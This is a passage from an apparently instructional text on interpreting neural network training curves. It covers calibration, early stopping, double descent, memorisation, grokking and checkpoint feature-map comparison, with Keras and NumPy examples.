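| Earlier | 7 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.40 | 70% | 0.525 |
| Later | 8 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.02 | 80% | 0.823 |

The probabilities are those the network assigns to the correct class. The network classifies one more picture correctly than before, and the correctly classified pictures now add very little to the loss. But each of the two misclassified pictures adds −ln 0.02 = 3.9, and together they account for 95% of the total.

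This happens because the training loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training picture correctly. Raising a probability from 0.95 to 0.99 still lowers the loss, and the easiest way to do that is to make all the logits larger. On validation pictures, larger logits make the wrong predictions more confident too.

You can check for this in a real run by using the recorder's saved probabilities to sort the validation pictures by loss. If a few confident mistakes cause most of the increase in loss and accuracy is steady, the network's decisions haven't got worse, but a fall in accuracy means they have.

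### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When it predicts a class with a probability of about 0.8, it should be right about 80% of the time. In the example, the average probability of the predicted class is 0.67 at the earlier moment, close to the accuracy of 70%. By the later moment the network has become overconfident, with an average probability of 0.96 but an accuracy of only 80%.

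With a few hundred pictures or more, you can group the predictions by probability, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average probability with the accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of pictures in each group.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation were important factors in calibration. Since calibration depends on such choices, it has to be measured for a current network rather than inferred from the 2017 result.

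On most of their datasets, a very simple correction called temperature scaling worked surprisingly well. It divides every logit by one number T, chosen to minimise the loss on the validation set:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

For the ten pictures at the later moment, the best T is close to 3. Dividing the logits by 3 lowers the correct class's probability from 0.95 to 0.73 on the pictures classified correctly and raises it from 0.02 to 0.21 on the misclassified ones, so the loss falls from 0.823 to 0.562. Accuracy stays at 80%, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. Most of the rise in loss therefore came from logits that were too large, which dividing by T can correct after training.

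This kind of overconfidence does no harm if a program only uses the predicted class, but it matters if the probability affects a decision, for example if a person checks every picture with a probability below 0.9. According to *Controlled Improvement and Error Analysis*, training for too long makes predictions worse on small datasets, but on large ones it may only make the network overconfident.

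### Early stopping

Early stopping ends a run when the validation result stops improving. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech recommend always using it. Their illustration has a single clear turning point, which real curves often lack. Slides from the University of Toronto call the smooth textbook picture "basically a fairytale", though one with a true moral.

A setting called patience deals with the noise. It is the number of epochs without a new best result that the program waits before it stops. Suppose the validation losses in the first eight epochs are 0.60, 0.55, 0.57, 0.56, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. With a patience of 1, training stops after epoch 3 and the best loss is 0.55. With a patience of 3, it continues past the bump, finds 0.52 at epoch 5 and stops after epoch 8. Osterrieder (2025), in *Overfitting vs Underfitting*, uses a patience of 10, which looks like this in Keras:

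```python
stop = keras.callbacks.EarlyStopping(
    monitor="val_loss", patience=10, restore_best_weights=True)
```

Without the last argument, Keras keeps the weights from the final epoch, which is ten epochs past the best one. If a schedule lowers the learning rate during the run, the patience should be long enough to reach the next reduction, since the loss often falls again after it.

The quantity to monitor depends on how people will use the network. In the ten-picture example, the earlier checkpoint has the lower loss, but the later one has the higher accuracy. Loss is the better choice if the probabilities matter and nobody will recalibrate them. Accuracy is better if only the predicted class matters, but it is noisier on a small validation set.

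The textbook trains for all 50 or 100 epochs instead of stopping early, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. This gives the same protection against overfitting as early stopping, and it also shows what happens after the minimum.

Either way, choosing the best epoch biases the validation result upward. Suppose the true accuracy stays at 80% for 40 epochs, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 40 such values is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the curve peaks at about 81.1%. Choosing the best of 20 such runs raises the expected peak to about 81.6%. The bias is smaller in a real run because neighbouring epochs make many of the same mistakes, but the reported accuracy should still come from the test set.

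### Double descent

Stopping early relies on the assumption that a validation result that has started to get worse will not recover. But in *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that the test error of some networks fell, rose and then fell again as training continued. In some of these networks, the final error was lower than the first minimum.

They trained ResNet-18 networks and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual. In many runs they added label noise by giving a fixed share of the training pictures, such as 10% or 20%, a random wrong label. These pictures kept their wrong labels throughout training, so the network could memorise them. They measured the error against correct labels.

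With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the result depended on the width of the network:

| Network | Test error during training |
|---|---|
| Too small to fit the training set | Falls throughout |
| Just large enough to fit it | Falls, then rises |
| Much larger | Falls, rises, then falls again |

To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training pictures it can fit with an average training error of about zero. This number depends on the length of training as well as the size of the network. They hypothesize that more complexity can raise test error when the number is close to the size of the training set (the critical region), but lowers it when the number is well below or well above that size. A large network passes through the critical region around the time that its training error reaches zero.

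The intuition is that a network that can only just fit the data has practically one way to fit it, so forcing it to fit wrong labels too spoils what it learned from the correct ones. A larger network has many ways to fit the same labels, and gradient descent tends to find one that also works on new pictures. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) illustrates this with curves through a set of points. A polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through all the points and still follows the true curve closely. The intuition is plausible, but OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes the mechanism in deep networks as an open question.

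Nakkiran and colleagues report no double descent over epochs in any setting without added label noise. They did find some noise-free cases of a related effect, in which test error rises and then falls as the network gets larger. They regard noise as a stand-in for anything that makes the labels hard for the network to fit, so in principle a difficult dataset with correct labels could also produce double descent over epochs.

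Later work narrowed down the conditions for epochwise double descent. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested label noise from 0% to 10% on CIFAR-10, with several network widths and ten seeds for each combination. The effect didn't appear at any width below 2.5% noise. At 10% noise, it was strong in the widest networks. Narrower networks showed little or none of it at any noise level tested. With 20% noise, reducing the images to their 100 largest principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between images, removed the effect. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), also with 20% noise, only the convolutional networks wide enough to fit the training set showed the effect within 4,000 epochs. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) is a more recent study of the effect with noisy labels.

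Early stopping with some patience therefore remains a sensible rule for a small, carefully labelled dataset. The 2.5% threshold, which would be 50 wrong labels in the cats-versus-dogs training set, is only a guide because it comes from one dataset. Checking 200 random labels by hand gives a rough estimate of the noise. If all 200 are right, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the labels are wrong.

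Even when the error falls a second time, stopping at the first minimum may not hurt performance. The 2021 paper identifies a range of conditions in which the effect occurs but early stopping makes it safe to ignore. Nakkiran and colleagues note that many of the effects they observed disappear with optimal early stopping.

A longer run is worth trying if the labels are noisy and the network is large enough to memorise them. A patience of 10 epochs could easily end such a run during the rise before a second descent. It is better to save the best checkpoint and continue well after training accuracy reaches 100%. The textbook's first run gets close to 100% only near the end of its 50 epochs, so its plot couldn't show a second descent even if a longer run would produce one.

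The validation error is the curve to watch in such a run. If validation loss rises while accuracy stays steady, the network may only be growing overconfident. Delayed generalisation is a different phenomenon, in which validation accuracy stays near chance until long after the network has fitted the training set, then rises.

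## What an averaged curve hides

A training loss near zero means the network gives a high probability to the correct label for nearly every training picture. The training curve can look almost the same whether the network has learned a rule that also works on new pictures or has memorised the training labels. The mean loss also hides when the network learns each class. It may decline gently while the network suddenly learns one class in epoch 15 and another in epoch 35.

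### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in image training sets with random ones, so the networks had no rule to learn. Each picture kept the same random label in every epoch, so the network could memorise it. They used the same learning rate and other settings as for the true labels. The table shows runs without augmentation, dropout or weight decay.

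| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The small Inception network fits its 50,000 training pictures perfectly with either the true labels or random ones, so training accuracy can't distinguish a network that classifies about 86% of new pictures correctly from one that does no better than chance. Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay, although a small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

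The training curves did differ a little. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly, and the whole run took only a small constant factor longer. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes the slow start to gradients that largely cancel early in training, because pictures with wrong labels push the weights in conflicting directions. A late start is weak evidence of wrong labels, because a low learning rate also causes one.

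Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n examples of d numbers each. The cats-versus-dogs training set has 2,000 pictures of 97,200 numbers each, so 101,200 weights would be enough. The textbook's network has about fifteen times as many. The proof concerns a different architecture and doesn't show that training would find the right weights, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

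The same experiment is a useful control for training curves, much as the untrained network is for feature-map grids:

```python
y_random = rng.permutation(y_train)          # same class sizes, no rule
fresh = keras.models.clone_model(model)      # new random weights
fresh.compile(optimizer="adam", loss="binary_crossentropy")
control = Recorder({"train": (x_train, y_random), "val": (x_val, y_val)})
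fresh.fit(x_train, y_random, batch_size=64, epochs=100,
          callbacks=[control])
```

Training on shuffled labels shows how fast the network can memorise 2,000 pictures. If it fits the true labels no faster, it is probably making little use of patterns that the pictures share.

### What memorising networks do differently

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, accepted that networks can memorise noise but argued that they learn real data differently. They trained a fully connected network for one epoch from each of 100 starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, which makes sense if some examples fit simple patterns and others don't. When they replaced the images with noise, error rates varied between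 examples only about as much as they would by chance.

When networks were trained on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. The networks therefore learned general patterns first and memorised later, which helps explain why early stopping works with noisy labels. Dropout slowed the memorisation of random labels with little effect on validation accuracy for real data.

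Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that any of this requires rethinking generalisation. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that isn't a neural network, also fits noisy labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly and still predicts new pictures reasonably well. Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. The polynomial mostly uses low-order terms when the data follow a simple curve, but it can still fit pure noise by using the more heavily penalised high-order terms. Wilson argues that decades-old theories already cover models like this, which can fit anything but prefer simple solutions. Both sides accept that a network can fit random labels and disagree about which theory explains good test results, so the dispute doesn't change how to read a training curve.

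You can detect memorisation without any correct labels by training several networks and comparing their predictions. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different random weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, each grew more confident during training, but they disagreed more and more. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set.

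With two classes, two networks that guess independently agree on half of the pictures. Two networks with 84% accuracy and independent mistakes would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of them. Real networks usually agree more than that because they often misclassify the same pictures. Both networks may also use the same shortcut, so high agreement doesn't prove that they learned a good rule.

Attri and Guth also measured how many epochs a network needs to reach 95% accuracy on n training pictures. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number was close to a + b/n. The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 whether the labels were true or random, while a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. With b = 75,000, this gives:

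| Training pictures | Epochs with true labels | Epochs with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 |
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 |

The two training curves are therefore more alike on a small training set, where memorisation is also a greater concern. This result needs some caution, because Arpit and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which larger training sets, especially noisy ones, took more epochs to fit. The two groups used different networks, and Attri and Guth found that the trend can also depend on batch size.

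The weights may contain further clues. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner layers had low rank after training on true labels, meaning their weights combined only a few independent patterns, but much higher rank after training on random labels. Memorising networks may still contain something useful. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites work by Ketha and Ramaswamy in which probes (simple classifiers fitted to a network's inner layers) generalised better in this setting.

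### Sudden learning behind a smooth mean

Suppose a network learns ten equally common classes one after another, each over a few epochs. The loss of class k at epoch t is:

loss = 0.1 + 2.2 / (1 + e^(t − 5k))

The loss for each class starts at about 2.3, the value for an uninformed guess among ten classes, and drops to 0.1 around epoch 5k. The table shows two of the classes and the mean of all ten.

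| Epoch | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 2.29 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Class 7 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Mean of all ten | 1.97 | 1.75 | 1.53 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The loss of a single class falls by about 0.5 in its steepest epoch. The mean loss never falls by more than 0.06 in an epoch, and over this range it stays within about 0.01 of a straight line. Ten classes improving slowly together could produce exactly the same mean, so the mean can't show whether individual classes improved suddenly or gradually.

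In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for this effect in real networks, all of them small language models. They split the loss in two ways.

The simpler way to split the loss is by example, which for a language model means by predicted token (a word or a piece of one). But predicting one token may depend on several skills that the network learns at different times, so the method also splits each token's loss by direction in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. For a small step along a direction, the loss changes by roughly the slope in that direction times the distance moved.

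Suppose a training step moves the weights by 0.1 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If a token's loss has slopes of −3 and 1.5 in those directions, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.3. The two changes cancel, so the token's ordinary loss curve stays flat.

The full method, called POLCA, works like this:

1. At a series of checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out any part that earlier directions already cover.
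2. Discard directions along which the average loss doesn't fall over the whole run, since these mostly reflect the weights swinging back and forth.
3. For each token and each remaining direction, add up the changes in loss over training, with a correction for curvature.
4. Group the tokens whose curves have a similar shape along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying. In 257 + 168, for example, 7 + 8 makes 15, so the tens digit needs an extra 1. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the position of the digit in the answer. None isolated carrying, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. In the best POLCA group, 97% did. About 36% of the POLCA groups also changed suddenly after step 1,000, when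 the mean loss was already flat, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

The 97% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because POLCA forms separate groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce one very pure group. However, one of the two directions that the paper examines most closely already gave a group in which 90% of tokens involved a carry, so the result doesn't come only from picking the best of many groups.

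In a second model, trained on English Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels for these groups by looking at typical examples, so this evidence is weaker than that from the addition test, where they knew the skills in advance. They say the method could in principle work on any deep network, but their experiments don't show how common such hidden changes are in image classifiers.

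In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) link sudden changes in an image classifier's error to particular classes. These changes occur as a penalty on the squared weights grows, not over training time. The team started with fully connected networks that had already learned to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gradually strengthened the penalty, retraining to convergence each time. The error rose in five pronounced jumps. Accuracy for each digit showed that the networks lost the ability to recognize particular digits at particular jumps. Three networks trained from different starting points gave practically identical curves.

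A gradual change in the penalty on a network's weights can have a sudden effect. Suppose recognising one digit lowers the error by 0.2 but adds 50 to the sum of the squared weights. If the penalty is β times that sum, recognising the digit lowers the total loss only when 50β is below 0.2, so β must be below 0.004. Just above that value, the network with the lowest total loss no longer recognises the digit. In this study the average error shows the jumps, but the curves for each digit are needed to see what the network lost.

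### Grokking

The delayed generalisation mentioned at the end of the previous section is called grokking. Validation accuracy rises long after training accuracy does, sometimes from chance to 100%.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered it in *Grokking*, using a small transformer that learned tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Here 5 / 2 = 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 97 + 5. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and a random half formed the training set. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, so it had no information about which numbers were close together.

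Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. These curves need a logarithmic step axis, because on a linear one the whole rise in training accuracy would occupy the first 0.1% of the plot. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling again, as in double descent. Early stopping would have ended the run long before the network learned the rule.

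The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Grokking was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. In another task, when the training set held about 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. For one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to train on.

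*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines what happens during the long plateau. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113 and found that it used trigonometric identities. This finding let them separate the general method from what the network had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) defines the two resulting measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the general method contributes to the answer, and excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the memorised part does.

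| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Suddenly drops | Continues to fall | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the network was building the general method and relying less on memorised answers, but the ordinary curves would not show this. Test loss dropped only once the network also removed the memorised part, which had been interfering with its answers to new questions.

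These measures couldn't have predicted the drop during the run. Researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that the technique may not work on other tasks. The sum of the squared weights is easier to record because it doesn't require understanding the network. It also fell during the plateau, but weight decay shrinks weights in ordinary runs too, so a fall doesn't show that grokking is coming.

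Weight decay probably causes much of the change in this network, since the general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. But grokking can happen without it, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step run.

### Is there grokking in image networks?

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on MNIST, but only after they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant well above 1. The network was fully connected, not convolutional. It didn't grok with the standard initial weights, and the paper calls the enlarged weights "a bit artificial".

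Their explanation is that a network with very large weights can easily fit the training set, but generalises well only if the overall size of its weights is in a certain range. Once the training loss is near zero, weight decay is often the main force that still moves the weights, and it shrinks them slowly. If the weights start at size w₀ and have to shrink to w_c, the delay is about:

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

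Weights that start six times too large and shrink by a fraction γ = 0.0001 (0.01%) per step need about ln(6)/γ = 1.79/0.0001 = 17,900 steps to reach the right size. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. On MNIST, the measured delay followed this inverse relation over a range of moderate weight decays.

Liu and colleagues also suggest why ordinary image tasks don't show the effect. On MNIST, a network that represents the digits poorly can still get about 95% of the test images right, so its test accuracy has little room to jump late in training. On modular arithmetic, a network with a poor representation does no better than guessing.

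Later experiments support the role of the initial weights but don't show grokking under conditions much closer to normal practice. In *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024), grokking on MNIST appeared with large initial weights but not with the default ones. The two runs also used different optimisers and learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) again uses MNIST and a fully connected network, and multiplies the initial weights by 6 in the grokking condition and by 1 in the other.

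None of this gives much reason to expect grokking in a convolutional network trained on photographs with default settings. If the cats-versus-dogs network had 100% training accuracy and 50% validation accuracy, wrong labels or a mistake in preparing the validation pictures would be a far more likely explanation than the network being about to learn a general rule. Checking 50 pictures and their labels takes a few minutes, while grokking could take a thousand times as long as the original run.

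### Plotting classes, subgroups and single pictures

The remedy for an average that hides too much is to plot its parts. The recorder from the section on logging already saves the accuracy for cats and dogs and the probability for every picture, so none of this requires another run:

```python
rows = recorder.rows[1:]                     # skip the untrained network
p = np.stack([row["train_p"] for row in rows])   # epochs × pictures
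correct = np.where(y_train == 1, p, 1 - p)
losses = -np.log(np.clip(correct, 1e-7, 1))
right = correct > 0.5
forgotten = (right[:-1] & ~right[1:]).sum(axis=0)
never_right = ~right.any(axis=0)
```

`losses[:, i]` is the loss curve of picture i. If `group` is a boolean array that marks a subgroup of pictures, `losses[:, group].mean(axis=1)` is the average curve for that subgroup. Useful subgroups for this dataset might be puppies, black cats, or pictures taken outdoors. Someone has to label these by hand, but a few hundred pictures are enough for a first look. The validation curves, computed the same way from `val_p` and `y_val`, are the ones to use for judging how well the network handles a subgroup.

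You can also split the curve by whether the labels are correct or wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) does this for CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, and plots how much of each group the network has memorised. Networks memorised the annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial ones, probably because people make mistakes on ambiguous pictures. You can make a similar plot for your own data by flipping the labels of 50 training pictures in a separate test run. When the loss on those 50 starts to fall, the network has begun to memorise. It may memorise real mistakes earlier, since they are more plausible than flipped labels.

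`forgotten` is a picture's forgetting count, the number of times it goes from right to wrong from one epoch to the next. A picture with the sequence wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right has a count of 2. These counts show changes that accuracy hides. If 40 pictures go from right to wrong in an epoch and 40 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

Pictures with high counts are worth looking at, as are those in `never_right`. Some will have wrong labels, and others will show an unusual breed or an animal half hidden behind a chair. A high count can also come from a probability that hovers around 0.5. If the network got a picture right or wrong at random in each of 50 epochs, the expected count would be 49/4, or about 12, although the loss might barely move. The picture's loss curve shows whether the changes are small crossings like these or large swings. Repeating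 the run with a few other seeds, as Arpit and colleagues did with 100 starting points, shows whether the same pictures are difficult every time.

Splitting the data also makes it easy to find sudden changes that are only noise. Ten classes over 50 epochs give 490 epoch-to-epoch changes, and even if all were random, the largest would typically be about three standard deviations from the average. A jump is more convincing if it is larger than that, lasts for several epochs and happens again with a different seed. It may come at a different epoch in each run, so it is better to look at the runs separately than to average them, which would smooth the jump out.

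## Comparing feature maps at different points in training

If the accuracy for one class suddenly rises at epoch 15, the training curve shows when the network improved but not what changed inside it. Comparing feature-map grids from just before and just after the rise can help identify the change, but only if the weights from both points still exist.

### Saving and lining up the checkpoints

Deep Learning with Python keeps only the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so a comparison needs extra code. Networks usually change fastest at the start, and with batches of 64, the first epoch of the cats-versus-dogs network already has 32 steps. This callback copies the weights several times during that epoch and once after every epoch:

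```python
class Snapshots(keras.callbacks.Callback):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.step, self.saved = 0, {}

    def save(self):
        self.saved[self.step] = [w.copy() for w in self.model.get_weights()]

    def on_train_begin(self, logs=None):
        self.save()

    def on_train_batch_end(self, batch, logs=None):
        self.step += 1
        if self.step in (1, 2, 4, 8, 16):
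            self.save()

    def on_epoch_end(self, epoch, logs=None):
        self.save()

snapshots = Snapshots()                      # add to callbacks in fit()
```

A run of 50 epochs gives 56 copies, which take about 350 MB of memory. Keeping every copy in memory doesn't work for large networks. *DeepTracker* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2018) reports that a log of ResNet-50's training on ImageNet can exceed a couple of terabytes, even when it covers only a sample of the steps. For networks like this, you can keep the latest ten checkpoints on disk and permanently save the ones around any bend in the curve. Useful bends include those at the minimum of the validation loss, at any change in the learning rate, and at a sudden drop in the loss, either overall or for one class.

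The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Choose five to eight checkpoints, including the untrained network.
2. Choose the pictures and, in a wide layer, about 16 random channels, before looking at any grids.
3. Run the same prepared pictures through every checkpoint in inference mode.
4. Plot the training curve, mark each checkpoint on it with a vertical line, and place the grids underneath in the same order.

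The `probe` model shares its weights with `model`, so `model.set_weights(snapshots.saved[320])` makes it compute the maps from the end of epoch 10.

### One colour scale for all checkpoints

Activations often grow a lot during training, so the grids need the same colour limits throughout. Suppose a channel responds to a cat's ear with an activation of 2 at every checkpoint, while its response to the collar grows:

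| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the ear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation at the collar | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Shade of the ear, each map divided by its maximum | 255 | 128 | 26 |
| Shade of the ear, fixed scale from 0 to 20 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Scaling each panel separately makes the channel's response to the ear appear to weaken, although that response never changed. It can also hide a real change, because the panels would look identical if both activations grew tenfold.

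The 99th percentile is again a reasonable upper limit, computed over all the chosen checkpoints.

A panel can get brighter without any change in the network's predictions. If a filter's weights and bias double, its whole feature map doubles, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). If the next layer also halves its weights for that channel, the prediction stays the same. Printing the correlation between a channel's old and new maps helps here, because scaling a map by a positive factor doesn't change the correlation.

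### Why channels match within a run but not between runs

Within one run, channel 5 at epoch 10 and channel 5 at epoch 11 come from the same filter, with its weights changed by a few small steps. Comparing their feature maps makes sense, even though what the filter responds to may change.

Channel numbering is arbitrary from one training run to another. Swapping two filters, along with the next layer's weights for them, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer with 32 channels has 32! (about 10³⁵) equivalent orderings. The random initial weights determine which ordering a run ends up with. Two runs may also divide the same information among their channels differently. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) trained two small networks on the same toy problem from different starting points. The most active units of the two networks looked quite different, but suitable combinations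 of units were nearly identical, apart from their signs.

### Features from epoch 1 to epoch 64

Zeiler and Fergus made the best-known pictures of this kind. They randomly selected channels in each layer of their ImageNet network and showed each channel's strongest activation over all training images, projected back to pixels, at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They took this as a reason to train until the network has fully converged.

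We can't tell exactly when the upper layers changed, because there are no pictures between epochs 40 and 64. Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving, and smaller steps make any layer look more settled. They enhanced the colour contrast too, so the strength of the colours isn't informative.

A channel's picture can change suddenly between epochs because a different image now activates the channel most strongly. Suppose image A activates a channel at 5.0 and image B at 4.9, and an epoch later the values are 5.1 and 5.2. The channel has barely changed, but its picture switches from A to B. Recording which image each picture came from shows when this happens. Projecting the activation for one fixed image at every epoch avoids these switches.

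### Do early layers settle first?

Raghu and colleagues tested this with a measure of similarity between two versions of a layer. It treats each channel as a list of its activations on many images and works as follows:

1. In each version, keep the combinations of channels that account for 99% of the variance.
2. Find pairs of combinations, one from each version, that correlate as strongly as possible.
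3. Average these correlations.

The result is 1 if each version is a linear mixture of the other, even if their grids look completely different, as with the rotated channels described earlier.

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final version, in a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Layers near the input generally reached their final form first, though the very top layers were an exception. They then stopped training the layers one after another, starting from the bottom. In a ten-layer network, this would freeze layer 3 after 30% of the run. Test accuracy didn't suffer and even seemed to improve, so further training of the lower layers probably mattered little.

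But part of this order is built in. A layer's maps depend on all the layers before it, so they usually can't settle while the earlier maps are still changing. The first layer may also start with a high similarity to its trained version. In the cats-versus-dogs network, each first-layer filter combines 27 numbers, and 32 random filters almost certainly preserve all 27. Before the ReLU, the trained layer's maps are therefore linear combinations of the untrained layer's maps, and without step 1 the similarity would be 1 before training begins. A plot of similarity should include the untrained network as a baseline.

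Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallower layers tend to converge faster, but their account is about weights and gradients rather than the similarity of activations. They argue that shallower layers have flatter minima, so their gradients are more stable and they can train faster. The two measures can disagree, because a layer's maps can change when earlier layers change even if its own weights stay fixed, and its weights can double without affecting the similarity at all.

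Why shallow layers stop changing first is still in dispute. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that they might have reached a good state, or that useful gradients might no longer reach them. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) used a training method that gives each layer its own objective, so that no gradient has to travel back from the output, and found that deeper layers still reached a target accuracy later than shallow ones. Fading gradients can't explain the order there, but those networks were fully connected, and the cause may differ in ordinary training.

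The size of the difference between layers can also change during training. For networks with normalisation layers, *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) shows that the layers' effective learning rates become equal over time if the learning rate is constant, but drift further apart if it exceeds a critical value.

A settled early layer is weak evidence that the rest of the network has settled. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) followed a ResNet-18 through double descent. The first-layer filters changed only slightly between epochs 13, 42 and 1,000, even though the test error changed direction at the first two. Of the four layers examined for a preference for shapes or textures, only the deepest, layer 17, showed a clear transition, which someone comparing only first-layer grids would have missed.

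### Numbers to record at each checkpoint

As Liu and colleagues note, choosing what to compare by hand is hard when there are many filters, images and training steps. A few numbers per layer can show which checkpoints deserve a closer look. This code computes three of them, with `images` and `labels` holding a fixed set of 100 validation pictures and their classes:

```python
rows, old = [], None
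for step, weights in snapshots.saved.items():
    model.set_weights(weights)
    f = probe.predict(images, verbose=0)[6]  # fourth convolutional layer
    z = (f - f.mean(axis=(0, 1, 2))) / (f.std(axis=(0, 1, 2)) + 1e-8)
    x = f.mean(axis=(1, 2))                  # pictures × channels
    m = x.mean(axis=0)
    between = sum((labels == c).sum()
                  * ((x[labels == c].mean(axis=0) - m) ** 2).sum()
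                  for c in (0, 1))
    same = np.nan if old is None else np.median(
        (old * z).mean(axis=(0, 1, 2)))
    rows.append((step, (f == 0).mean(), same,
                 between / ((x - m) ** 2).sum()))
    old = z
```

A rising share of zeros in the feature maps can mean that the channels are becoming more selective or that some are dying. The earlier test for dead channels distinguishes the two cases.

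**Change between checkpoints.** The code gives the median correlation between each channel's maps and its maps at the previous checkpoint. These correlations are comparable only when the checkpoints are the same number of steps apart. Small changes can add up, so the correlation with the final checkpoint is also useful.

**Class separation.** This is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that lies between the classes:

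separation = B / (B + W)

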